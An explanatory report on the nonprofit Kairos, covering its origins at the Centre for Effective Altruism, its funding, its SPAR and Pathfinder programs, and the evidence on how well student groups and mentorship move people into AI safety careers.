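# Kairos's theory of change and its place in the AI safety talent pipeline

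## What Kairos is and how it grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism

Kairos is a nonprofit that recruits and trains people for work in AI safety. It funds and mentors student clubs through its Pathfinder Fellowship, and it runs SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), in which early-career people spend three months on a research project under a mentor. Its theory of change (how it expects its work to achieve its goal) is roughly that the field needs more capable people than it has, and many who could help never hear of it or find a way in. A university club, followed by a mentor and a first project, should bring more of them into full-time jobs in the field, where they make it more likely that the arrival of very powerful AI goes well.

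AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially systems more capable than today's. Technical researchers study how to train models to do what their developers intend, how to test them for dangerous abilities and how to detect misbehavior. Others work on laws, standards and international agreements. Field-building means increasing the number, skill or coordination of the people doing this work. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* describes it as supporting existing researchers while "lowering barriers to entry and further expanding the community".

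University AI safety groups are the student-run part of that effort. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, began its fall 2026 semester with an interest meeting on August 26 and took applications until September 6 for two introductory fellowships, one in AI safety and one in AI policy. Such fellowships are usually reading and discussion courses, not paid posts. Members who want to go further can find research opportunities, mentors and career contacts through the group. The costs are modest, and organizers can ask the Pathfinder Fellowship to cover expenses such as computing time, speaker events and pizza.

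### The spin-off

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Part of its work is helping students run effective altruism clubs. It did this mainly through the Organizer Support Program, which, according to CEA's *Launch and grow your university group*, gave organizers three weeks of mentoring before the semester and the option to continue during it. For a year CEA also ran an invitation-only version for people organizing AI safety groups.

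In December 2023, Agustín Covarrubias, whom CEA had hired to lead its support for those groups, wrote a plan for moving the work out of CEA. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) identified the lack of specialized support as the biggest gap to fill. Dozens of AI safety groups and dozens of field-building organizations existed by then, but nobody coordinated the early part of the pipeline, and CEA had stepped in because nobody else had. AI safety groups needed technical training, their own ways of talking to the public, and advice that kept up with a fast-moving field. CEA could not simply copy any of these from its effective altruism material.

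The Organizer Support Program had "a public identity that's heavily focused on EA groups", Covarrubias wrote, and a separate brand would help in finding organizers outside the movement. In the plan, Covarrubias acknowledged that this would matter less if most good organizers turned out to come from effective altruism networks anyway. Covarrubias also cited early evidence that field-building was unusually cost-effective, but called the best available models of it "still pretty simplistic" and suspected that they missed the spillover effects of student groups. The case for the spin-off therefore rested much more on what people running these programs had seen than on measurement.

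CEA made a similar case in spring 2024, when it advertised for a second founder in *CEA seeks co-founder for AI safety group support spin-off*. AI safety groups had modeled themselves on effective altruism groups, but CEA wrote that not all of those methods transferred well. The groups had no inherent link to effective altruism, so an independent organization could address a wider audience. No funder had yet committed money. CEA expected to know by mid-July whether the project would go ahead, and offered to pay the co-founder in the meantime.

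In June 2024 CEA opened applications for the Fieldbuilder Support Program, an AI safety counterpart to its older program that it would soon spin off. Good Ventures, the foundation behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, records a later grant of $886,285 to Kairos for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups. On October 25, Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced the new organization in *Introducing Kairos*. Its name is Greek for the right moment to act. It had two programs, the Fieldbuilder Support Program, then in its second round, and SPAR, then in its fifth. Only the first came from CEA's groups team; SPAR was an existing program that Kairos took over.

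### The money moves too

At this point the clubs still got mentoring and money from different places. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid group expenses and some organizers' wages through its own program, which it gave up in two steps. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that effective altruism groups would apply to CEA from the start of 2025, while AI safety groups would keep applying to Open Philanthropy. Rose explained that funding student groups well takes a lot of energy and that Open Philanthropy had little other contact with organizers. It had been "an okay home" for the program, in Rose's view, but was unlikely to become an excellent one.

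Open Philanthropy handed the AI safety groups over to Kairos in July 2025. It wrote that it had previously had no clear candidate to take them on, but now saw Kairos as a strong team with a substantive track record. It also wrote that organizers did better with more active support than it had given them, and stressed that it valued student groups as highly as ever. Kairos promised to keep funding levels and the bar for funding similar. Pathfinder replaced both the old funding program and the Fieldbuilder Support Program. It accepts only groups focused on AI safety or AI policy and refers effective altruism groups to CEA, so the separation Covarrubias had proposed for mentoring now applies to funding too.

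Each student accepted into Pathfinder has regular calls with a mentor, who is an experienced organizer, and the student's group receives $500 to start. The student and mentor then draft a budget together, and Kairos bases the group's longer-term funding on it. If a group has no legal entity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, holds the money and issues a card with a spending cap, so students avoid the tax complications of receiving a grant in their own bank accounts. Organizers who have already been through the program don't need a mentor. They can apply for Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants* by submitting a budget at any time of year, and they hear back within a month.

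Kairos pays organizers for their own time only in selected cases, and only if they are graduate students. This follows a distinction that Open Philanthropy had already made. Rose reported that in surveys of funded organizers, stipends had raised motivation, hours and self-reported effectiveness by a "substantive" though not enormous amount, and that some people could not have organized without them. But organizers also reported that other students had a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments. Open Philanthropy stopped them for undergraduates but kept them for graduate students, because paying graduate students draws less disapproval and Rose thought their time costs more.

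Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on Rose's announcement that a funder who makes less cost-effective grants to look frugal is wasting money, and that organizers would find this harder to explain than a stipend. Another commenter answered that a club exists to attract students, so its reputation among them is part of what the funder is paying for. A third wanted an exception for students in financial need, since unpaid organizing favors those who can afford it. Rose judged that group expenses, such as retreats and food for events, had a better balance of costs and benefits than stipends. The announcement gave no figures for either, so it is hard to say who was right about cost-effectiveness.

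Pathfinder has grown quickly. Kairos counted 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in fall 2025, and in 2026 it reported more than 100 organizers per semester, up from 15 at the start.

### SPAR

SPAR is a remote, part-time program that runs twice a year. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months on technical or governance projects under a mentor's supervision. The fall 2025 round had 309 mentees on 80 projects. By 2026, a round had more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors, and Kairos was considering stipends and a third annual round, according to its job description *Head of SPAR*.

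Applications to Kairos have grown faster than places. Kairos received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If the earlier round had a little over 400 places, the number of applications per place rose from about six to about eleven or twelve. Kairos says that many of the additional applications are weaker, and that the number of strong ones has also risen, but more slowly.

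### Fifty million dollars

In 2026 Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The earlier $886,285 grant and a second one of $195,000 from June 2025, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), total about $1.1 million. Kairos must have handled other money in its early days, since it had distributed more than $1.4 million to student groups by autumn 2025, but $25 million a year is still a far larger budget. Eighteen employees at $270,000 each, the top salary in the new job advertisements, would cost just under $5 million a year before benefits, so most of the grant is presumably for running programs and starting new ones.

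Kairos wants to have 18 staff by the end of 2026. It had three in January and twelve when it announced the grant. In an earlier profile, Kairos had described its lean team as "a feature, not a bug". In the *Head of SPAR* advertisement, it expected to double in size by the end of 2027, but it later planned to double within six months.

The new staff will run many more programs. The Generator Residency, a joint project with the Berkeley research center Constellation, brought 27 people to Berkeley for three months in summer 2026 to work as generalists, who run programs and organizations and do not mainly do research. The Global Challenges Project, which Kairos took over, holds short workshops for promising students on careers in AI safety and biosecurity. Talent Commons is a database in which organizations share information, with consent, about applicants and program participants. Kairos' *What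 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes an early pilot of the database with Constellation and the research program MATS. Kairos Labs, due in early 2027, will incubate new organizations, with an emphasis on non-technical projects. Kairos is also setting up a team for short-lived opportunities that don't fit elsewhere, and wants to fund regional organizers who each support several student groups.

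Kairos says it is growing now partly because it had come to see the shortage of generalists as the field's tightest bottleneck, public interest had jumped, and more funding was available. The reason most relevant to student groups is a shorter time-to-impact, the gap between entering a program and doing useful full-time work. Kairos once put this at one to three years for its best participants and worried that students would arrive too late if powerful AI came soon. It now estimates five to nine months. That figure covers only the people it considers most promising, perhaps the top tenth of SPAR and the top 30 percent of Pathfinder, and Kairos says this subset is hard to define precisely. The estimate supports spending more on finding and helping such people, but it is much weaker evidence for the value of adding places for everyone else.

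Replies to the announcement were warm but included some warnings. One was that Kairos might scale too quickly and should be ready to fire people afterwards, or it could become an organization its leaders do not know how to steer. Another was that Kairos was spreading itself "quite thin" across many new directions and probably overestimating how clear the criteria for success would be in each, though the commenter admitted knowing little about its internal structure.

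The job list lends some support to the second worry. When Kairos announced the grant, it was still looking for heads of Kairos Labs, Groups, Special Projects and Talent Operations, so it had chosen most of these directions before finding people to lead them. Some of these directions are also harder to evaluate than others. One can count how many SPAR mentees publish papers or find jobs, but it is much less clear what would count as failure for a team with a broad mandate to pursue opportunities as they arise. Kairos calls all of these bets and says it will change them if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. That would be fairly easy for a small team with two programs, but it will probably be harder with eighteen people, several of whom were hired to lead one particular bet.

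### One funder

Nearly all the money in this history comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The arrangement helps Kairos, which can hire and plan for two years without constant fundraising and has a funder that has watched its work since the beginning. But Kairos also thanks Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind the new plans, so the grant is weaker evidence for those plans than an independent funder's backing would be. Open Philanthropy closed its own program when it handed the campus groups over, so a club that Kairos turns down can no longer apply there. One office's judgment, like the one on undergraduate stipends, can set the terms for clubs in many countries.

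Coefficient Giving's funding is also exposed to the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of its money to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, but a listing does not remove the exposure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost about 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspected that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, is heavily exposed to AI. One person Chen consulted cited a 10 percent estimate for such a crash and would have guessed higher.

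Another suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That may not reassure Kairos, which used to worry that students would not be ready in time. A slowdown would give them that time, so a crash could cut off funding just when slow, early training is most likely to work.

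## Where Kairos sits between student groups, BlueDot Impact and MATS

A person usually passes through several organizations' programs between first hearing about AI safety and getting a job in it. People in the field call this sequence the talent pipeline, and it has roughly six stages.

| Stage | What the person does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Learns that AI safety exists and that people work on it | Student groups; short workshops such as the Global Challenges Project |
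| Introductory course | Reads and discusses the main ideas over several weeks | BlueDot Impact; student groups, including Harvard's AISST and MIT's MAIA |
| Skills training | Learns to build machine learning models and experiment on them | ARENA; self-study |
| First mentored project | Does part-time research with an experienced person | SPAR |
| Full-time fellowship | Does research, or runs a project, for several months | MATS; the Generator Residency for generalists |
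| Job | Works in the field full time | Research organizations, AI companies, governments |

Kairos's own programs, SPAR and the Generator Residency, come at the later stages. At the first two it works mostly through clubs.

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation described a researcher's usual path as BlueDot, then ARENA, SPAR, MATS and a junior research post. They mentioned university groups only as a way in for generalists, who run a strong group and then hope that a field-building organization is hiring. University groups may still matter to researchers, since many members presumably first hear of BlueDot or SPAR through their group, but a future researcher can evidently complete this path without joining one.

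### One student's route

A second-year computer science student who becomes interested in AI safety in September may well have to start online, because only 37 of the top 100 US universities have an AI safety group (Chin and Rodskog, 2026, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*). The introductory course that BlueDot grew out of took about four hours a week for seven weeks, with 90 minutes of discussion and the rest reading. Courses like this are not especially hard to get into. The Harvard and MIT groups enrolled about 130 of some 230 applicants in fall 2022.

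The next program is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes it as a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that pays for travel, housing and meals. Applicants need Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability. The last round ran from October 5 to November 6, 2026, when most students have classes. But ARENA publishes its full curriculum online, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* tells technical applicants to complete it, so the student will probably work through it alone.

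SPAR took applications for its spring 2026 round from December 17 to January 14, and projects ran from mid-February to mid-May. A mentee does roughly 65 to 260 hours of research in that time. Each mentor chooses their own mentees, so an applicant's odds depend on which projects they apply to and how many. In fall 2025, 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. Some of that gap may exist because keener or stronger applicants apply to more projects. The most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. The odds have probably worsened since then, because the number of applications has grown.

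MATS, the last step before a job, describes its program as 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. Fellows work in Berkeley or London and receive $1,250 a week. MATS made offers to 5.7 percent of applicants in summer 2026.

The calendar makes it hard for a student to go straight from SPAR to MATS. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 cohort on September 6, more than four months ahead. With a similar gap, applications for a June cohort would close before a spring SPAR project had produced much to show. The student would have to take time off from a degree for an autumn or winter cohort, or wait until the following summer. So the full route takes well over a year even if every program accepts the student the first time. Kairos's estimate of five to nine months for its most promising participants leaves little room for both SPAR and MATS, so those people presumably skip a step.

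Skipping stages seems to be common. In a set of 218 MATS alumni profiles, only 33 people had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand, and at most 13 had come straight from SPAR. SPAR was much smaller when many of them applied, so newer cohorts may differ. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts MATS in the most advanced of three stages of readiness but calls its own placements "somewhat vibes based". The route is probably better understood as a rough order of difficulty than as steps most researchers have taken.

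### BlueDot Impact and the standard reading list

The introductory course dates from January 2021, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo created a curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The curriculum covered the basics of machine learning, the case that AGI could threaten humanity's survival, several approaches to preventing this, and careers. An effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, ran the course online, and people from that group later founded BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches courses on AI risk.

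Student groups adopted the curriculum because it left them little to do. It came with readings and a guide for discussion leaders, and participants needed no background in computer science. Organizers only had to advertise it, sort people into groups of four to six and lead a weekly conversation. Nine university groups ran it in spring 2022, more than half of the groups then known to have substantial AI safety activities. Even the Harvard and MIT organizers, who had much more expertise to draw on than most, thought that a curriculum of their own "would likely have been significantly worse".

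They still changed a good deal, lengthening the course from seven weekly meetings of 90 minutes to ten of two hours so that people could eat and do the readings in the room. They reported that this greatly improved comprehension and discussion. If a reading went badly with groups that met early in the week, they replaced it for the later groups. They planned to share their version with organizers elsewhere, so another club could end up teaching Harvard's adaptation of Ngo's course.

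Some organizers preferred other material. One, who had just helped start a group at the University of Southern California, had mixed AGI Safety Fundamentals with ML Safety Scholars, a course built around coding projects and published papers. Members seemed to prefer the coding assignments, but AGI Safety Fundamentals included more arguments that AGI could be catastrophic. Many members were still unconvinced of this, so the organizer planned to use somewhat more material of that kind.

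BlueDot's online teaching also competes with the clubs it supplies. In 2022, organizers with little time were told they could just advertise the online course instead of teaching their own, which might take them a couple of hours. Students would get the same readings, but the club would do little more than recruit for another organization's program. BlueDot can also suit students who miss a club's deadline. Its courses on AGI strategy and AI governance had application deadlines on November 8 and 15, 2026, two months after the Virginia club closed its fall intake. BlueDot reaches people outside universities too. One research manager at MATS spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, then changed careers in 2025 after taking BlueDot courses and joining another program, AI Safety Camp.

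A club's main advantage is probably in reaching students who have never heard of AI safety. They would never look for an online course, but a classmate can talk them into coming to a meeting. Kairos has an interest in both routes because either can produce SPAR applicants. Placing BlueDot first on the research path only describes where people tend to go and is not evidence of a partnership.

### MATS and its 80 percent

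Like SPAR, MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) matches people with mentors for about three months of research and doesn't formally require experience in AI safety. The biggest practical difference is that MATS is full-time and in person, so it is hard to combine with a degree or a job. Many SPAR mentees have never done research, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*.

MATS also selects differently. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out applicants clearly below a minimum bar, and MATS scored the rest. In the experimental track, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. MATS reduced the research score by up to 40 percent if an applicant's experience was far from the projects they wanted. A SPAR project in a related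 area should therefore help with the largest part of the score. Mentors saw 804 applicants and ranked 189 of them, and 126 got offers.

MATS applicants tend to have a lot of formal education. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* puts 36 percent of applicants to the previous cohort at master's level and 28 percent at doctoral level. The program also accepts people without doctorates. In winter 2023–24, MATS reported that 48 percent of participants were still studying for a degree and 10 percent had a PhD.

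SPAR supplies applicants to MATS and draws some of its own mentors from there. MATS advises applicants to get research experience in programs like SPAR, and MATS staff attend SPAR's Demo Day, where mentees present their work. SPAR lists MATS among the organizations its mentors come from, and in *Apps now open for Spring 2026* it asks for mentors with the research experience of "a late PhD student or a MATS scholar". Kairos and MATS also piloted the Talent Commons database together.

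MATS reports that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent co-founded start-ups in the field. There are good reasons not to apply these figures to SPAR, even though it is also a mentorship program.

Selection is the most obvious one. Many of the people MATS picks were already close to getting a job, and the figure does not show how many would have found one anyway. SPAR's latest ratio of places to applications may be close to MATS's, but its applicants are less experienced, so it ends up with a different group of people. SPAR mentees also work between a seventh and a bit over half as many hours as MATS participants, usually alongside other commitments. Many still have a degree to finish, so even a successful mentee may go on to another program before looking for a job. If that program is MATS, both organizations can count the same person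 as a success.

It would also be hard to believe that 80 percent of SPAR's 800 or so mentees a year took jobs in the field. That would be about 640 people, and Kairos and Constellation estimate that AI safety has only a few thousand researchers in total. MATS could not take most of them either, because a cohort has about 120 places.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) mentions another rough estimate of about 80 percent across several fellowships, but cautions that the true share may be lower, particularly for short or remote programs. It also points out that a program whose participants are less committed to AI safety may keep fewer of them in the field but have more room to change what they do. A lower figure for SPAR would therefore not by itself mean that it achieves less per person.

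Even the evidence for MATS is limited. Its 2025 alumni survey got 123 replies, from roughly a quarter of its alumni, and MATS warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to answer.

### The Harvard and MIT groups

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) grew out of a group of about 15 students from both universities who met weekly to read papers. In three months in autumn 2022, the group became two large organizations with introductory courses, retreats, a research program and an office near Harvard, according to their organizers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

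The organizers thought their recruiting had worked well. They advertised in advanced mathematics and computer science classes, asked members to message friends directly, and presented AI safety as an interesting technical problem more than as a way to do good. Nearly all their discussion leaders had done research on the topic they taught, and most were PhD students. Newcomers and researchers could run into each other at the office. Two retreats drew 85 people, several of whom said afterwards they were much more likely to pursue a career in the field.

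Retention was weaker. About 60 of the 130 people in the technical introductory course were still attending when the organizers wrote, although a much smaller course on AI governance had kept 14 of its 15 participants. MIT lost more people than Harvard. The organizers weren't sure why, but suspected the late start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends joining together and a dislike of reading groups at MIT. They had also spent too much effort on beginners and too little on members who already knew the basics. Many participants liked the recent work on interpretability (how to understand what happens inside a model) best, but the organizers had scheduled it for weeks seven and eight, when many people had already left.

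The research program paired 20 students with mentors but didn't start until late October, so most of the students got little done. One organizer guessed that almost none of them had done research before, and thought the program was valuable mostly for the skills they learned. The organizer advised the new group at USC, which lacked experienced mentors, to teach machine learning instead, because a badly supervised project could put students off AI safety. SPAR, which also began with student groups, avoids this problem by finding mentors elsewhere. SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* names groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford as the original organizers, who matched students around the world with advisors.

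The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a professional organization that worked alongside the volunteer clubs. It partnered with them on a machine learning bootcamp in January 2023 for students who cared about AI safety but had little technical experience, and it was hiring people to support the local community. CBAI's work in one metropolitan area resembled what Kairos later set out to do for clubs in many places. AISST and MAIA are both still active and ran a workshop together in 2026.

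AISST and MAIA, the AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT, have clearly served as an example for Kairos. Chin and Rodskog, who run a Kairos-funded project to start clubs at universities without one, cite them as reading groups that became "some of the field's strongest talent pipelines". It is not publicly clear whether Kairos funds or mentors either group today, though both can apply to Pathfinder like any other AI safety club. SPAR has mentors from Harvard and MIT, but they may have no connection to the student groups.

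Their example is also hard to copy. More than a dozen organizers each put in over ten hours a week in 2022, and several worked on the groups nearly full time. A new Pathfinder club may have only one or two busy students to run it. USC is now on Chin and Rodskog's list of strong universities that need a club, so the USC group that asked Harvard and MIT for advice in 2022 seems not to have lasted.

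## Do student groups and early mentorship produce the people the field needs?

Kairos's case for its programs depends on five premises:

1. The AI safety field has fewer capable people than it needs.
2. Student groups and mentored projects move students into the field.
3. Many of those students would not have entered it otherwise.
4. They arrive soon enough to matter.
5. Their work makes harm from advanced AI less likely.

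Good evidence for one premise does little to support the others. A club could send twenty members into AI safety jobs and still achieve little if nineteen of them were already heading for those jobs. The premise that the work reduces risk is about AI safety itself. The other four are about people and careers, and organizers have collected at least some numbers on each.

### Which people are missing

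In 2022, when many effective altruism clubs were considering turning towards AI safety, one organizer argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was a mistake because fewer than 1 percent of a club's members would be able to get jobs in the field. The AI company Anthropic and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research had recently received about a hundred applicants for every technical opening. The organizer thought students should stop community building and instead find people who could plausibly fill the vacancies and prepare them for those jobs. Online courses and workshops shared between universities could do most of this with far less organizer time than a club at every university.

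An organizer at Georgia Tech replied that the two employers' job advertisements had almost no hard requirements, so they were bound to attract unqualified applicants. General AI clubs also do fine even though good AI jobs are hard to get. And because people apply to several employers, a hundred applicants per opening at one of them does not mean that only 1 percent of applicants find a job. *AI safety university groups*, from the same year, listed policy research, security, operations and communications among the work the field needed done.

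The point about wasted effort is harder to answer, and some organizers took a middle position that would keep the clubs but focus them more on recruiting. *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* suggested that discussion may suit future conceptual researchers, but that machine learning students probably prefer projects and skill-building. More rigorous programs would also make it easier to spot talent.

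The field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work. Some jobs get hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what employers want, and those few tend to get several offers. So the field can be short of people while rejecting nearly everyone who applies. More applicants help only if some of them are better than the people already applying, or can do something different.

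Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the entry programs were producing the wrong mix of people. Clay had completed a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully to others. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each of those three accepted at most 2 percent of applicants. Clay argued that, as a result, many people running organizations or doing advocacy had first had to prove themselves as researchers, and were probably using their second-best skill. Someone just below the bar for a research fellowship might be outstanding in government but would be turned away before anyone found out. Clay spent about 30 hours on the research and reported medium confidence in most of it.

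One commenter, an experienced hiring manager, disagreed with part of this. They would choose a former researcher over a business-school graduate for a management job, because people management is easier to teach than the technical understanding needed to set good priorities. If that is right, researchers deserve some of the advantage they have in other roles.

Kairos came to a view close to Clay's. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz and colleagues (2026) expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with around 300 in programs for everyone else. They reported that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They said generalists are scarcer than researchers, but made no strong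 claim that generalists matter more.

Fellowship places are about as skewed toward research as the field itself. Topaz and colleagues also estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in the field today, compared with a few thousand researchers. That is roughly one to ten, while the ratio for fellowship places is about one to eight. The hiring reports are much better evidence of a shortage than this comparison. They come from conversations with about 30 senior leaders and from anecdotes about organizations that the post does not name.

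Part of the shortage may be outside Kairos's reach. In a small set of interviews with senior staff at AI safety organizations, published independently at around the same time, several people said that motivated junior generalists were not scarce, but that their organizations lacked people with years of experience in management, government or communications. One leader said that operations hiring was no longer among the organization's main problems. A student who has run a club for two years may well be able to run a fellowship, but does not have the experience these organizations lack.

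Kairos's own programs fit poorly with its diagnosis. SPAR is one of the research fellowships counted in the larger number, and with over 400 mentees twice a year, it could account for a third or more of the total. Pathfinder is listed as a non-research program, but the great majority of its fellows intend to become researchers. Topaz and colleagues estimate that Pathfinder and a few places in another fellowship together lead to only 5 to 10 field-building generalists being hired each year.

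There may also be too few jobs for the people being trained. If the field has 3,000 researchers and grows by 30 percent a year, it has room for 900 new ones annually, but fellowships train more than twice that many. Some people do several fellowships, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, Topaz and colleagues themselves think each additional researcher now adds less, especially outside the top 10 percent. That weakens the case for expanding SPAR, unless a larger program also finds more people at the very top.

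### From a reading group to a job

The most quoted evidence for student groups is a 2023 survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, published in Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The funder asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their careers. The most common answer was university groups, which 82 people (25 percent) named. Twenty percent named the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, 12 percent named effective altruism conferences, and only 2 percent named MATS, which was still very new.

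Bergal, who works on the funder's field-building team, gives several reasons for caution. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organizations it was evaluating, and people may have named projects the funder supported because the funder was asking. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022, before Kairos existed. Bergal also thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism then than do now. A good share of the 82 were presumably in effective altruism clubs, which Kairos does not fund. AI Safety Seeding Initiative, Chin and Rodskog's Kairos-funded project, cites the survey in support of new AI safety clubs without distinguishing them from effective altruism clubs.

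The survey also has a more basic limit. Its respondents were people in the field, or close to it, who described how they got there. Their answers show that clubs were part of many successful careers, but not what happened to everyone else who joined a club. Finding that out would require surveying club members, whether or not they entered the field.

Georgia Tech's group has published more about its members than most student groups. In the 2024–25 academic year, it received over 160 applications for its introductory course and ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students. It estimated that over 90 percent of its organizers and engaged members had taken the course, but under 20 percent of course participants became engaged members.

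The following year went much better. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reported more than 15 members placed in paid fellowships and full-time jobs, and called it an outlier year. Its admissions add up to about 169 places on the technical and policy courses, or roughly nine placements for every hundred places. This ratio isn't the share of students who got jobs, because the group counts fellowships and jobs together and some of the people placed had joined in earlier years. The destinations also include "many SPAR streams", which are further training.

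Students often got stuck between the course and a research program. Most weren't ready for something like MATS, and few professors worked on AI safety. The organizers formed six project teams and mentored them, but expected only two to produce anything publishable. They also asked students to develop ideas from SPAR's project list and offered to help them find mentors, but none of the students carried on independently. Of about 40 people who joined study groups based on the ARENA curriculum, two were still working with the club.

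SPAR exists to fill this gap, and its output is respectable for a part-time program. *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, Kairos's home page in late 2025, listed more than 800 people supported and more than 50 publications. At about four mentees per project, that would be about one publication for every four projects. But SPAR has far more applicants than places, so most club members who apply won't get in. An organizer at the University of Chicago's group said in 2025 that even impressive first-year students had a fairly low chance of getting in, so the group was providing their first research experience itself.

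The University of British Columbia's group tested whether a course changes what people want to do. Lucy and Josh, the group's founders, asked participants to rate their intention to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI on a five-point scale. They received 22 anonymous replies after the first session and 16 after the seventh, and the answers barely changed.

With so few replies, a real shift of half a point could easily go unnoticed. But people who lose interest tend to drop out, which should have raised the average at the end even if nobody had changed their mind. The small difference is therefore a bit worse for the course than it looks. Josh had hoped that many students think so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect them, but he concluded that the data were evidence against this.

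Yet about seven of the little over 50 people the group's programs had reached now work in AI safety. The founders think the club played a causal role for at least some of them. That share is far above the 1 percent that the organizer in 2022 had expected, though the numbers are tiny and other clubs may have done worse without writing about it.

These results fit together if clubs mostly find people who are already interested in AI safety and help them act on that interest. Georgia Tech's organizers say almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship, or is likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest early. They now advise other clubs to concentrate on a few motivated members and have more one-on-one conversations. One student went to dinner with an organizer, was helping to run the club within about a week, and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous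 capabilities.

The career stories Bergal collected to accompany the survey look similar. Long before college, Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research thought superintelligence would be scary, but he credits the Harvard group with making an AI safety career a serious option. Max Nadeau, now at Coefficient Giving, had worried about human-level AI since high school but had no idea anyone was working on it. Bergal says these examples are cherry-picked, but they do show how a club could change the careers of people who were already worried about AI.

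### The count of 80

In 2026 Kairos said that around 80 people had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after going through its programs. To count them, it gave an AI agent all its historical program data and had the agent search for people who now work in AI safety. Staff then checked each person by hand and kept those whose employer they considered committed to AI safety or AI policy. Kairos calls this a relatively high bar and describes the resulting count as conservative.

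Kairos did not publish a rate, but its late-2025 home page provides enough for a rough estimate. The page lists more than 800 people supported through SPAR and more than 120 organizers supported through Pathfinder. Eighty out of 920 is just under 9 percent.

That figure could be too low. The agent will have missed people with little public information about their jobs, and the strict test for employers excludes some people who do relevant work elsewhere. Anyone who took part in both programs is counted twice in the 920. Many participants are still studying and may take a job in the field later.

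The most obvious upward bias in the rate is that the count of jobs is newer than the count of participants. By mid-2026 Kairos had trained over 1,000 people. Adding 400 mentees and 100 organizers for a further round of each program brings the denominator above 1,400 and lowers the rate to about 6 percent. The count of 80 may also include people from Kairos's newer programs, who aren't in the denominator. The rate so far seems to be between 5 and 10 percent, and it could rise as students graduate.

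This calculation leaves out ordinary club members. Pathfinder's participants are the organizers, so a student who joined a Kairos-funded club and then found a job through MATS probably isn't among the 80. The count is therefore some evidence about SPAR and about organizers, but almost none about whether clubs help the people who attend them.

The larger question is how many of the 80 would have entered the field anyway. Kairos believes it is mostly responsible for a large fraction of these outcomes. It says it meets people early, many of them had no contact with any other AI safety program, and surveys before and after its programs support this belief, but it has not published the survey results. Contact with Kairos alone is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone whose only program was SPAR still had to hear of it and apply, so they were already looking for a way in and might have found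 another.

Unlike Kairos, BlueDot Impact has published a breakdown of how its course affected participants' careers. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 people from that year's course, or 37 percent of the cohort, now work roughly full time on AI safety. Eighteen of them already did when the course began. BlueDot compared people's 2022 career plans with their 2024 survey answers and estimated that 20 of the other 105 would not be in the field without the course. It says it helped the remaining 85 have an impact sooner.

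BlueDot claims credit for about 19 percent of the people who entered the field after starting its course. The same share of Kairos's 80 would be 15 people. Kairos's share might well be higher, since three months of supervised research probably does more for a person's job prospects than a reading course, and organizers are often in touch with Kairos for a year or more. It could also be lower, because people who apply to a research program tend to be further along. In an illustration about BlueDot, 80,000 Hours supposes even more cautiously that the courses made each person only 10 percent more likely to join the field. By that figure, Kairos would get credit for eight people.

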